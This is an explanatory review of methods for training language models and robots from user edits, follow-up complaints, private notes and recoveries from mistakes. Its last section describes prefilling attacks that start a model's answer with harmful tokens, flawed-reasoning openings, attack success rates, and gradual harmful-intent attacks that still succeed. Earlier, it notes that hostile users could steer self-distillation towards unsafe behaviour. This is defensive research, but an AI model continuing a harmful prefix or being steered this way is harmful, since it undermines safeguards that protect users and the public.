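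When the editors were thorough, DPO made summaries worse than no training did. Misra and colleagues noticed that models trained with DPO, alone or jointly, tended to repeat the same text until they reached the length limit. The researchers cut off long repetitions before measuring how much editing the summaries needed, but the 1.08 may still reflect unstable training more than a failure to learn what the users wanted.

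For emails, DPO beat imitation with both kinds of editor. With thorough editors, the joint method was no better than DPO, and with partial ones it was much worse. Misra and colleagues suspect they gave imitation the wrong weight. They had picked the weight that best predicted other edits, which isn't necessarily the one that saves users the most editing. The overall pattern was similar when a different language model played the users in the test.

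They used the amount of editing to choose between the three trained models, but didn't train a model on it because their method for doing so was hard to implement. The selection algorithm tried all three models on new requests and increasingly used the one whose text needed the least editing. Developers could use such an algorithm when they don't know how thorough their users are.

DPO did better than imitation in three of the four columns, and adding the drafts to imitation helped in three of the four. This suggests the draft contains useful information about what users want. But the methods differ in more than the data they use. A stricter test would pair each edited text with some other poor response instead of the draft the user corrected. In the robot simulations by Metz and colleagues, using a real attempt as the worse half of a pair had no consistent advantage over using random behaviour.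 Misra and colleagues didn't make this comparison with text.

### Edits by professional translators

Translation agencies have long paid people to correct machine translations, so researchers can test these methods on edits by real people. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Exel and colleagues, 2024) uses 7,000 corrected translations from English to German and 9,290 from English to Russian. It notes that people are less reliable when they choose between two translations than when they rate translations on a five-point scale. Editors don't have to choose, because they write the version they prefer themselves. Learning from their edits this way assumes that the edits are improvements, which the revision bias gives some reason to doubt.

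The table shows scores from an automatic measure of translation quality, on which higher is better.

| Training | German | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.33 | 85.50 |
| Imitation | 95.63 | 95.29 |
| Preference pairs | 95.87 | 89.65 |
| Imitation, then pairs with further imitation | 95.91 | 95.85 |

Training on the edited text first and then on the pairs gave the best results in both languages, although the gain over imitation was small. Training on the pairs alone worked badly in Russian. Before training, the model often translated its instructions into Russian and ignored the text it was supposed to translate. Preference training makes one response more probable relative to another, but if both are very unlikely initially, the model may still write neither. Berger and colleagues conclude that imitation has to make good translations likely before preference training.

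The drafts in that study came from other translation systems, not from the model being trained. This is common, since companies replace their models faster than they can collect new edits. At Amazon, Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (*StalePO*, 2026) had translators' edits of an older system's output and wanted to improve a newer model whose translations were already better than the edited texts in most respects. The edited texts were still better in a few ways, such as following the company's style guide.

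Imitating the edited texts raised the share of Hindi translations that passed seven quality checks by only 1.8 percentage points. DPO left the share essentially unchanged, lowering it by 0.4 points. Dhaipule and colleagues then designed a method that doesn't treat either text as an example to copy. It tends to make both less likely, the draft more so than the edit. It also penalises the new model for becoming less likely to produce its own earlier translation, and it limits how far the probabilities shift at each word. With this method, the share rose by 14.9 points as judged by a language model and by 13.8 points as judged by professional translators. Style and fluency improved, but accuracy got slightly worse.

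The researchers had selected Hindi edits that improved style and punctuation. With unselected Turkish edits, the gain was 4.6 points. Even so, a model learned something from edited texts that were mostly worse than its own. It used the difference between the draft and the edit as evidence of what translators wanted, without treating the edited text as the best possible translation. Training with DPO on the same pairs taught the model almost nothing, so a record of the draft helps only if the training method uses it well.

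### Users who settle for good enough

Professional translators are paid to find errors, but other people may stop editing once a text is usable. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) tested simplified versions of Gao and colleagues' methods with both GPT-4o and people as users, asking both to adapt summaries for an audience such as children watching television.

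When GPT-4o played the user, two methods of learning from edits beat a system that learned nothing after just one edited summary, but then stopped improving. In tests with 30 people, one method brought no significant improvement across ten summaries. The other did, but the eight people who used it seemed to have mostly cut sentences and rephrased little, and waiting for a slower system may have tired them. Gröner and Chiou conclude that neither method was worth the extra computation for real users.

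GPT-4o's edits were more consistent and more extreme than people's, so its preferences were easier to infer. People's edits also led to vague descriptions of their preferences. In one case, the system correctly recorded that a user had shortened the summary a lot, but not by how much, and its later summaries were no shorter.

Gao and colleagues had also tested their system with three human editors, but told them which preferences to apply. That test shows whether the system's drafts matched a known preference, but not whether the system could have inferred the preference from people's own edits.

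Before editing, Gröner and Chiou's participants rated how appropriate each summary was. These ratings had a correlation of only −0.32 with the amount they then changed, so for a given person, the amount of editing accounted for about a tenth of the variation in how appropriate the drafts seemed. This is a serious problem for training a model to minimize editing, because users may leave a draft unchanged either because it is excellent or because they didn't bother to edit it. Gröner and Chiou excluded 16 people who left the first summary unchanged because they assumed these people weren't taking the task seriously, although a less strict rule led to similar conclusions. A company that saves its users' edits can't easily tell users who didn't bother from satisfied ones.

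A change is much better evidence of what a person dislikes than the absence of a change is of what they accept. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Maya dislikes the phrase "going forward" in a draft. If she dislikes it, she is so busy that she fixes it only 40% of the time. If she doesn't mind it, she still changes it 2% of the time for some other reason. The probability that she dislikes the phrase rises to 95% if she changes it, but falls only to 38% if she leaves it. Imitation treats a phrase she leaves as part of a good example, so the model learns to use it again. DPO is less likely to have this effect, because the phrase appears in both the original and the edited draft, and the training depends mainly on how they differ.

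Rewriting from scratch causes the opposite problem. If Maya deletes the whole draft, the measured edit is very large, whether she hated the tone or had decided to ask for something else. The preference pair is also hard to interpret when almost every word is different. If she writes the email in another program instead, the developer gets no edit, so the saved edits come mostly from drafts that users thought were worth fixing.

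### The pull of the draft

Even people who care about the wording keep much of what the model wrote. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to write pieces in which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows and apologies. They wrote some alone, and for others they edited a draft that a language model had written from details they supplied. The researchers compared the texts using software that represents a writer's style as a list of numbers.

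Editing made the drafts more like each person's own writing, not just more human in general. But the edited texts were closer in style to the model's writing than to what the same people wrote alone. Different people's edited texts also resembled one another more than their unassisted texts did. Dhaipule and colleagues describe something similar in translation, where editors tend to keep the vocabulary and sentence structure of the system's output they are correcting.

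The participants felt that the edited texts represented their style as well as the texts they had written alone. They may have missed traces of the model's style, or the software may have measured features that they didn't care about. If Maya is just as happy with the edited version, the draft's influence does her no harm, but the final text is still poor evidence of how she would have written it herself. The comparison is weakened by the fact that people did different tasks alone and with a draft, and that nobody was going to hear the vows.

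The individual changes looked more personal than the finished texts. One participant replaced "cozy" with "comfortable", and another replaced "assistance" with "help". Without the model's draft, a developer can't distinguish the words people chose from the words the model supplied, so training a new model to imitate the final text partly trains it to copy the old model.

### Edits that add what the user knows

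Some of the edits in that study corrected facts rather than style. Participants reported such corrections in about 31% of the edited texts, and one changed "Zoom" to a "WhatsApp video call". The model had no information about which app the person used, so training it on this edit could teach it to guess.

In medicine, it is risky to infer what people want from their edits. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) examines notes that an AI system drafted from conversations between clinicians and patients. It estimates that in more than 45% of the notes that clinicians edited, at least one change relied on information the system never had. If a doctor adds a recent lab result, for example, the model may already be aiming for the kind of note the doctor wants, in which case the edit shows only that the doctor knew more.

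Real clinicians' edits are private, so Jeong and colleagues made artificial ones for a public set of hospital records. They had a language model edit AI-written summaries of hospital stays to match the content and style of clinicians' own summaries, then trained three small models to imitate the edited versions. The trained models' summaries covered more of what clinicians consider important but also contained more claims that the patient's records did not support. For one model, an automatic rating of accuracy fell from 3.39 to 1.94 out of 5.

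To prevent this, the researchers used a language model to break each edit into separate changes, check each change against the records, and undo those the records didn't support. After training on the filtered summaries, the same model scored 3.32 for accuracy and kept nearly all of its gain in coverage. Nurse practitioners compared summaries of ten hospital stays from trained and untrained models. They found the untrained models' summaries better supported in eight of the ten when compared with those from models trained on raw edits, but in only one when compared with those from models trained on filtered edits. A developer could also check finished notes against the records without having the drafts, so the experiment doesn't isolate what the drafts contributed.

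The researchers also tried to separate edits that most clinicians would make from those that reflected one clinician's taste, which was much harder. Three nurse practitioners all agreed on only 16 of 25 edits, and the language model matched their majority view on 13. When the researchers removed the edits classified as personal as well, two of the three models covered less of what clinicians consider important, probably because some of those edits reflected what other clinicians wanted too.

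## Learning from follow-up messages and reported thoughts

People often reply to a chatbot's answer by saying what was wrong with it or asking for a different version, instead of editing it themselves. These follow-ups are plentiful, but they seldom contain a better answer, so a developer can't train a model to imitate them or pair them with the original, as they could with an edited answer.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, illustrate their method with a user who asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model replies, "YES, water is wet." The user objects, "I said YES or NO only." Nobody has written the correct answer, but the model could probably write it now, because the complaint makes the mistake obvious. The method uses what the model can do after the complaint to change how it answers the first time.

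### Scoring the answer again

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. After the user complains, the software adds the complaint to the original request as a hint. The same model then calculates how likely it would have been, given that hint, to write each token of its old answer. A token's score is the change in its log-probability:

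score of token i = log π(yᵢ | x, o, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) − log π(yᵢ | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁)

Here π is the probability that the model gives to a token, x is the conversation up to the answer, o is the user's follow-up, and y₁…yᵢ₋₁ are the tokens that came before yᵢ. With made-up probabilities, the first three tokens might score like this:

| Token | Probability without the complaint | Probability with the complaint | Score |
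|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.80 | 0.90 | +0.12 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| water | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.34 |

Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. In this example, it hardly changes the probability of "YES" but makes the comma after it much less likely. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, so other continuations become more likely, including ending the answer there. "Water" gets only a small penalty because each token is scored given the tokens before it, and a model that has already written "YES," will probably keep going.

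Kleine Buening and colleagues call this self-distillation, because the model learns from a better-informed version of itself. Unlike training on preference pairs, it gives every token its own score. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that it needs no new answers, preference pairs or reward model when developers apply it to saved conversations.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also relate the scores to the user's reward function. They assume that the user chooses a follow-up according to a version of the Boltzmann-rational model, and that the language model responds to it as Bayes' rule would require. The average score of a whole answer y is then

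average score = r(x, y) − log Z(x, y)

where r is the answer's reward to the user and Z is a normalising term. They take this to mean that the training implicitly pursues what the user wants. But Z also depends on the answer, so a better answer doesn't necessarily score higher. If the reward would be the same whatever the user wrote next, the two terms cancel and the average score is zero, however high the reward. The experiments are better evidence for the method than this argument.

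### Training on real conversations

The conversations came from WildChat, a collection of more than a million that people agreed to share in return for free access to ChatGPT. Kleine Buening and colleagues first trained on about 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a subset selected for signs of feedback. They then repeated the training with 14,000 random WildChat conversations. The table shows how one model, Qwen3-8B, scored on standard tests before and after training (higher is better).

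| Test | Before | After selected conversations | After random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard v2 (maths and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard v2 (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The selected conversations improved every score modestly. Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, improved more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9 to 46.1, but got slightly worse at maths and coding.

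Older models had written the answers in these conversations, so Kleine Buening and colleagues checked whether Qwen3-4B could have improved just by imitating those answers. Imitation lowered its AlpacaEval score to 18.9, so the improvement seems to have come from the follow-up messages.

In another test, a language model played users with fixed tastes, such as a preference for short, casual answers a beginner could follow. After 50 exchanges, a judge that was given the user's taste preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's more than 85% of the time. When the simulated user switched to the opposite taste, the trained model soon adapted. But the same language model played both the user and the judge, and simulated users probably state their tastes more consistently than real ones.

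Self-distillation can also worsen a model's performance when the training data change. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) tested a related version in which a model re-scored its attempts at reasoning problems after seeing a correct solution. The model's performance fell significantly when later training used different kinds of data. Kleine Buening and colleagues taught a model three user preferences in turn, and it retained the earlier ones. That was an easier test, because none of the preferences conflicted.

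### Rewriting the answer instead

*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model can learn from feedback by reconsidering its original attempt or by imitating a corrected one. Work on follow-up messages began with corrected answers.

*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to search WildChat for messages in which users sounded satisfied or dissatisfied. GPT-4 summarised what each user seemed to want, such as a more concise answer, and wrote a new answer to match. Each new answer formed a preference pair with the one that had prompted the complaint. Shi and colleagues used the resulting 20,281 pairs to train three small models, first by imitation and then with DPO.

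The trained models improved, but most of the improvement may have come from GPT-4. Training raised Phi 3's score on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult requests, from 15.4 to 32.4. The score reached 30.5 when Phi 3 was instead trained on pairs that GPT-4 had written and ranked without any information from users. Qwen 2 did slightly better on AlpacaEval when trained without the user information.

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, made a cleaner comparison by having a small Llama model rewrite its own answers, so that no stronger model was involved. In one condition the model had its earlier answer and the user's follow-up, and in the other it had only the original request. They trained the model on each set of rewrites, and a judge that imitated each user compared the results with ChatGPT's original answers. The untrained model won 32.5% of the time,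 the model trained on fresh rewrites 46.3%, and the model trained on rewrites guided by follow-ups 52.0%. Most of the gain therefore came without the follow-ups, which added 5.7 percentage points.

The gain also depended heavily on removing bad examples. Jin and colleagues discarded rewrites that a reward model scored below the original answer, along with other low-quality pairs. Training on follow-ups improved the result by 23.4 percentage points with this filtering, but by only 2.5 without it.

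Follow-ups can help even if they don't explain how to fix an answer. Jin and colleagues also simulated users who pointed out which step of a maths solution was wrong but didn't correct it. Training on rewrites prompted by these comments raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%.

### Noisy messages or biased judges?

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that using follow-up messages can make training worse. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had complained about, either from scratch or using the complaint, and trained two smaller models to imitate the results. With WildChat data, using the complaints raised one model's score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, each with a second turn, from 6.38 to 6.86. On WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests, the same model's score fell from 28.0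 to 23.4, and the other's fell from 51.7 to 31.8.

One explanation Liu and colleagues suggest is that complaints often reveal wants that the original request left out. A model trained on complaints may learn to guess at unstated wants, which could help with vague requests but make the model follow precise ones less closely.

They also used a reward model to compare the rewrites directly. On conversations from another collection, the model preferred the complaint-based rewrite only 19% of the time when given just the original request. When it was also given the complaint, the figure rose to 48%, still just under half.

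Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that language models acting as judges miss the value of user feedback. They introduced errors into good answers to 500 difficult questions, for example by swapping cause and effect or deleting an essential detail. A language model then tried to improve each answer, with or without a message explaining how to fix it. A small model fixed 78% of the errors with the message and 43% without it, while a larger model fixed 96% and 86%. Telling a model only that the answer was wrong also helped, but less.

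They then looked at cases where the larger model fixed the error only with the help of the message. A strong language model judging the two versions should have chosen the corrected one every time, but it did so in only 55% of cases, and in 34% when the messages came from real users. The judge tended to miss errors that the model couldn't fix by itself, and it seemed to favour changes of style over changes of substance.

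This gives a plausible explanation for part of Liu and colleagues' result, since they too relied on automatic judges. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised answers without training a model on them, so they haven't shown that training on complaints works for complex requests. Their evidence from real users is also weaker than their evidence from artificial errors, for which they knew the correct answers. For real users, they used a language model to judge whether each revision had dealt with the complaint, and its judgments agreed with those of human annotators only slightly better than chance.

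### Messages that shouldn't change the model

Many follow-ups have nothing to do with the quality of the last answer. If Maya asks for an email and then asks what 27 × 4 is, her second message isn't evidence that the email was bad. Kleine Buening and colleagues found that such messages gave almost every token a score close to zero, so they had little effect on training and didn't need a separate filter.

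This doesn't help when a follow-up is relevant but expresses a new goal. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a formal version of a friendly email, and words such as "Hey" and "Quick" get large negative scores. If the user wanted a formal email all along, the model learns something useful. But she could send exactly the same message if she liked the first version and now wants another for her manager, and then the model learns to be formal with her colleagues too.

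Other follow-ups reveal a goal that most people don't share. Don-Yehiya and colleagues mention a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. That correction is useful for this person's next recipe, but a model shouldn't learn to make everyone's pasta vegan. The researchers used a language model to pick out feedback that should apply to anyone who asked the same question, and it kept only 47.9% of the cases.

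Users may also encourage harmful behaviour. Liu and colleagues found that people sometimes praised a model for answering requests it should have refused, so a developer who rewards praised answers could make the model less safe. As precautions, Shi and colleagues added the instruction "The response should be safe" when generating preferred answers and ran some conversations through an automatic moderation filter. They acknowledge that this isn't foolproof.

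Self-distillation has no comparable protection. According to Kleine Buening and colleagues, the method can't by itself distinguish a hostile user from a well-meaning one, and someone could steer a model towards unsafe behaviour over many conversations. They suggest including principles for interpreting feedback in the hint, but didn't test this.

Filtering with a reward model, as Jin and colleagues did, could remove some harmful examples. But if a reward model has the same blind spots as the judges that Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested, it will also discard some real corrections. Those corrections may be the most valuable examples, since the model couldn't have found the errors without the user.

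### What people thought but didn't type

All these methods depend on users saying what they think of an answer. For *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 1,058 people to write private notes while using a chatbot, to find out what users leave unsaid. Each person chose two everyday tasks and had ten minutes for each, with one of 20 language models. They could click a button to note why they had sent a message or how they reacted to an answer. The chatbot never received the notes.

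This produced 10,174 notes on 2,155 conversations. In one conversation, a user asks for help preparing for a trip and gets a standard checklist. The notes show that she is nervous because she has rarely travelled abroad, and that she finds the checklist generic, with nothing about her conference. Her next message asks only for a more structured breakdown. A model trained on that message alone might infer that she wanted better formatting.

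Few of the visible messages showed signs of trouble. GPT-5.4 labelled 57.0% of user messages as building on the previous task and only 2.9% as retrying or revising it. In WildChat, *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* counted 26.5% of messages as new attempts with feedback. Newer models may need fewer corrections, but the two categories also cover different things. A request for more detail could count as feedback in WildChat and as building on the task in ThoughtTrace.

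The private reactions were more critical than one would expect from the 2.9%. GPT-5.4 classified 72.2% of them as clearly positive and 3.4% as partly satisfied. The other 24.4% expressed dissatisfaction with an answer's content, style, or length and scope. People usually continued building on the task whatever their reaction, so treating this as a sign of satisfaction would often have been wrong.

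Follow-ups can also make users seem unhappier than they are. In WildFeedback, dissatisfied messages outnumbered satisfied ones by more than three to one, while in the private notes, positive reactions outnumbered negative ones by about three to one. The people, models and questions differed, but it makes sense that someone who likes an answer would use it without saying so.

Three leading models tried to infer the notes from the conversation, and another language model rated how closely their guesses matched the notes on a scale from 1 to 5. The guesses averaged 2.93 for people's reasons and 2.54 for their reactions, where 3 means a partial match. When guessing a reaction, the models could even see the user's next message, if there was one. The ratings may be a little low, since a person can have several reactions and write down only one.

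The notes also helped the same models predict users' next messages. Their predictions scored 21.6 out of 100 for similarity to the real message when the models saw only the conversation, and 30.6 when they also saw the notes. This comparison used only notes that a language model had rated as informative. Participants could add notes at any time, so some may have written a note after sending the message it helped to predict.

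### A thousand disappointments, 450 complaints

ThoughtTrace then tested whether notes were more useful than follow-up messages for training. It searched the same 1,985 conversations for answers that had disappointed users, once using the notes and once using the messages. The notes yielded 1,000 usable cases and the messages yielded 450. Notes have an advantage when the last answer in a conversation is bad, because a user who gives up sends no follow-up.

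These figures allow a rough estimate of how much we can learn when someone doesn't complain. Suppose 24% of answers disappoint people, 45% of those disappointments show in the next message, and satisfied people never complain. If someone doesn't complain, the chance that the answer disappointed them falls only from 24% to about 15%.

GPT-5.4 rewrote each disappointing answer using either the note or the follow-up. The team then used DPO to train a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on pairs of original and rewritten answers. For comparison, they also trained it on 1,000 pairs based on follow-ups in WildChat. The table shows how often a judge preferred each model's answers to the reference answers on Arena-Hard, adjusted for style.

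| Training | Pairs | Style-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22.5% |
| WildChat, guided by messages | 1,000 | 41.5% |
| ThoughtTrace, guided by messages | 450 | 43.6% |
| ThoughtTrace, guided by notes | 1,000 | 48.1% |

Training on notes therefore beat training on messages by 4.5 percentage points, but it used more than twice as many examples. The team left the numbers unequal on purpose, because finding more examples in the same conversations is one of the advantages of notes. The comparison is fair for a developer with a fixed set of conversations, but it doesn't show that a note reveals more than a complaint about the same answer. The WildChat result suggests that the number of pairs isn't the only thing that matters, since 1,000 WildChat pairs gave worse results than 450 from ThoughtTrace, although the WildChat conversations also had different users and older models.

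It is also unclear how much of the improvement over the untrained model, if any, came from users. GPT-5.4 is much stronger than the model in training, so its rewrites might have helped even if it hadn't seen the notes or messages. The team didn't test this. In the earlier experiment with Llama, rewriting without any feedback produced most of the gain, even though the model had no help from a stronger one.

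Arena-Hard uses an automatic judge to measure how well a model handles difficult requests in general. The people who wrote the notes never saw the rewritten answers. The higher score shows that the notes were useful for training, but not that the trained model better understood what those people wanted.

Even the counts of 1,000 and 450 are hard to compare directly, because participants were asked in the chat window to say where and why each answer satisfied or dissatisfied them, whereas nobody asked them to complain in their messages. Being asked can make people notice faults they would otherwise have ignored, or form firmer opinions. Some of the extra 550 cases may therefore be minor quibbles that came up only because participants were asked.

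Still, the notes have an advantage over the interpretations of writers' keystroke logs, because people described their reasons in their own words without first reading a machine's flattering account of them. To test whether the notes reveal more than a visible correction does, researchers could take answers that drew both a note and a complaint, have the same model write one new version from the note and another from the complaint, and ask the original user which they prefer.

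## Training a model on errors and their repair

So far, records of mistakes have mostly served as evidence of what a person wants. A developer can also train a model to imitate these records, which may then need different treatment. The threat that Maya deleted helps an observer work out what she was trying to do. But a model that learned to imitate her whole keystroke log would write threats and then delete them. Imitation doesn't require a theory of what Maya wanted, but the developer still has to decide which parts of the log the model should copy.

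### How small errors add up

Suppose a robot learns to hang up a shirt by imitating people who never fumble. The job has five stages, and the robot gets each one right 90% of the time. If any failure ends the attempt, the robot hangs up the shirt 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If it could notice a failure, go back to the start of that stage and retry once with the same odds, it would complete each stage 99% of the time and the whole job 95% of the time.

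Flawless demonstrations can't teach the robot how to recover when the hanger misses the collar, because they never include a miss. After a miss, the robot faces a situation unlike anything in its training data, so its next movement is likely to be poor too and may take it even further from the situations it was trained on. Adding more flawless demonstrations may make misses rarer, but it still won't show the robot what to do after one.

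### Back up, then try again

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) deliberately collected examples of recovery for *RaC*. They found such examples in only 3.68% of the episodes they sampled from DROID, a widely used collection of robot recordings. Their robot first learned from ordinary demonstrations. It then attempted the task while a person with a virtual-reality controller watched, ready to take over when it was about to fail.

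The operators followed two rules. The first was to return the robot to a familiar position before correcting its action. If the hanger missed the collar, the operator pulled it back before inserting it properly. A heat map on the screen marked the positions that were common in the original demonstrations. In an earlier method, HG-DAgger, operators mostly pushed ahead from wherever the robot had gone wrong. Backing up is usually easier to learn than pushing ahead, because the robot can retry from many positions, while the hanger has to enter the collar precisely. Once the robot is back in a familiar position, it can also use what it learned from the original demonstrations.

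The second rule was to end the attempt once the operator had completed the current stage. Otherwise, the later stages would have started from positions the robot might never reach by itself. Stopping also left operators more time for the early stages, which the robot has to complete before the later ones matter. In a simulated assembly task, stopping early gave better results for the same amount of data.

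Hu and colleagues also tested the method on three real tasks for a two-armed robot: hanging up a shirt, sealing an airtight container and packing a burger into a takeaway box. With 5 hours of data, the robot hung up the shirt in 78.3% of 60 trials. An earlier project, ALOHA Unleashed, had reached 75% with 5,345 demonstrations, which Hu and colleagues estimate took 89 hours to record. But the two projects used different robots and models, so recovery data may not account for the whole difference.

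In a more reliable comparison, on the same robot, the new method was at least twice as data-efficient as ordinary demonstrations and also beat HG-DAgger. Because of the cost, Hu and colleagues compared it with ordinary demonstrations on only one of the real tasks, hanging up the shirt.

The operators began by pulling the hanger out of the shirt. Software that infers goals by treating every movement as progress towards one might mistake removing the hanger for their goal. A robot can benefit from imitating the movement without inferring why they made it.

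### Robots that start well and recover badly

A robot's usual success rate predicts poorly how well it recovers from errors. For *RoboRecover*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 situations in two simulators where something had gone wrong but the robot could still complete the task. They could put different models in the same situation by replaying the actions that led to it.

In one simulator, a model called UnifoLM completed 98.83% of tasks from a normal start but only 48.00% from situations that required recovery. Another model, π0.5, did slightly worse from a normal start (94.17%) but recovered 64.40% of the time, the best result of the six models tested. Li and colleagues had removed situations that were very easy or nearly impossible for four reference models, so these figures don't show how often robots would recover in everyday use.

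In the other simulator, four models recovered from their own failures only 15% to 20% of the time, partly because each situation came from an attempt that the model had already failed. For each model's failures, the best of the other models recovered 58% to 70% of the time, so most of these failures could be recovered from.

Li and colleagues used other models' successful recoveries to train a separate controller for π0.5. When this controller took over for 30 steps, recovery rose from 64.4% to 71.2%. Rewinding the simulator by 30 steps worked better, at 74.0%, but a real robot can't undo a spill that way.

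### Teaching a language model to go back

A language model has a similar problem when it makes a mistake halfway through a calculation, because it has to continue from its own wrong step. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, point out that online articles seldom show how to do this. Writers usually delete the mistakes they notice before publishing.

To study how training on mistakes affects a model, Ye and colleagues used a program to generate school-level maths problems with solutions. Before each step of a solution, the program had a fixed chance of inserting a quantity that the model could not yet calculate, followed by a marker that meant "go back". Some models were trained only on flawless solutions, and others on solutions with these mistakes and corrections. Both groups received the same amount of text, so the second group saw fewer problems.

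In one version of the test, the hardest problems needed 23 operations, while the training problems needed at most 15. A model trained on flawless solutions solved 78% of the hardest problems. When the training solutions had a 50% chance of including a mistake and its correction before each step, accuracy rose to 94%.

When the chance of an inserted mistake was 20%, the models went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average, so they hadn't learned to make mistakes constantly. Suppose there are two valid continuations and eight invalid ones, and half of all continuations in the training data are mistakes. If the mistakes are random, each valid continuation appears 25% of the time and each invalid one only about 6%, so a model that favours the most common continuation will choose a valid one.

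People's mistakes are often less random. Leo, for example, always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger. If that mistake made up half the continuations, it would be twice as common as either valid option, and the model might learn to start with Leo's mistake and correct it afterwards. So the experiment doesn't show that imitating unedited records of people's work is equally safe.

Ye and colleagues also found that detecting a mistake is easier than fixing it. Even in models that had seen only flawless solutions, internal activity often indicated when the model had made a mistake. In another version of the test, making such a model try again whenever software detected a mistake raised accuracy only from 78% to 80%. Training from the start on mistakes and corrections raised it to about 95%. Adding these examples later with LoRA, a method that adjusts relatively few numbers in the model,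 brought no significant improvement.

### Good habits in wrong solutions

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a model benefits from the correct content of a worked solution or from the habits the solution displays. The experiments used Countdown, a game in which players combine numbers to reach a target, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

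Two small models, Qwen and Llama, practised the game through reinforcement learning, which rewarded successful answers. Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%. Before practising, Qwen already tended to check its work and abandon approaches that weren't working, which Llama seldom did. After training on solutions that showed these habits, Llama improved about as much as Qwen from the same practice.

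Llama did just as well when all of those solutions had wrong answers. Solutions filled with meaningless placeholder text left it at 30% to 35%, so length alone didn't explain the improvement. In this experiment, the habits shown in the solutions mattered more than whether the answers were correct. But Llama was then trained with rewards for correct answers, which could have removed any bad arithmetic it had picked up, so the result doesn't show that wrong solutions would be harmless without that second stage.

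More recent work makes training examples from models' own failures. In *Reflective Recovery*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) cut a model's wrong solutions in half and had the same model try to finish each one five times. They then trained it on the endings that reached the right answer. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2025, a difficult maths competition, for two model sizes. Both training methods used 6,000 solutions.

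| Training | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 40.0% |
| Correct solutions | 34.7% | 43.3% |
| Repaired solutions | 37.5% | 45.3% |

Training on repaired solutions worked better for both models, but by only two or three percentage points. The comparison has two weaknesses. The first half of a wrong solution may not contain the mistake, so some of these "repairs" may be ordinary correct reasoning. Wrong solutions also come more often from harder problems, which might be more useful for training even if the model never saw a mistake.

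In *ReTerm*, Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to agents that type commands into a computer. Whenever a small model failed a task, they saved the state of the computer and had a stronger model continue from there. The small model trained on the stronger model's successful attempts, then practised recovering from its own failures. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of such tasks, rose from 20.2% to 34.8%.

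The stronger model's help and the additional practice probably account for some of that gain. But the trained agent also recovered from five common kinds of error more often than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. *PivotOPD* (2026) similarly reports that, across 72 decisive mistakes in simulated household tasks, an agent recovered about nine times as often after training as before, and more often than an agent that had learned only to prevent such mistakes.

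### Safe endings to unsafe beginnings

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but a refusal can depend heavily on the first few words of the answer. If an attacker supplies the beginning of a harmful answer, the model may continue it. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) introduced "safety recovery examples" to prevent this. Each begins with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then abruptly switches to a refusal.

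The researchers trained Llama 2 to refuse 256 harmful requests. About half the time, the training answer began harmfully before turning to a refusal, and otherwise it contained only the refusal. They mixed in ordinary requests to preserve the model's other abilities. An attack that started the model's answer with five harmful tokens succeeded 42.1% of the time before this training and 2.8% afterwards. With 40 harmful tokens, the success rate fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. Further training on harmful examples could still weaken the model's refusals.

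Models that reason before answering can also go wrong during their reasoning. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) began a model's reasoning with the first 200 words of a less safe model's reasoning. The share of safe answers fell from 72% to 35%. They then trained other models to recover from such openings, rewarding them for good final answers. For harmless requests, they used overcautious openings so the models wouldn't learn to refuse everything. The models became safer and more helpful than models trained the same way without flawed openings.

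In that training, the flawed reasoning came from other models. In *Self-ReSET*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead let each model reason until a separate program detected that its reasoning had become unsafe. They saved the reasoning up to that point and later had the model practise recovering from there. The table shows how often three models resisted attacks in the WildJailbreak test.

| Model | Before training | Trained without flawed openings | With other models' openings | With its own openings |
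|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | 48.1% | 70.5% | 74.9% | 91.3% |
| DeepSeek-Llama-8B | 48.8% | 87.8% | 93.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.0% | 82.8% | 80.2% | 95.1% |

Each model improved most when trained on its own mistakes, although the margin was small for DeepSeek-Llama-8B. Subtler attacks still worked well. When harmful intent appeared gradually in apparently harmless reasoning, the two DeepSeek models resisted only 23.5% and 37% of the time.

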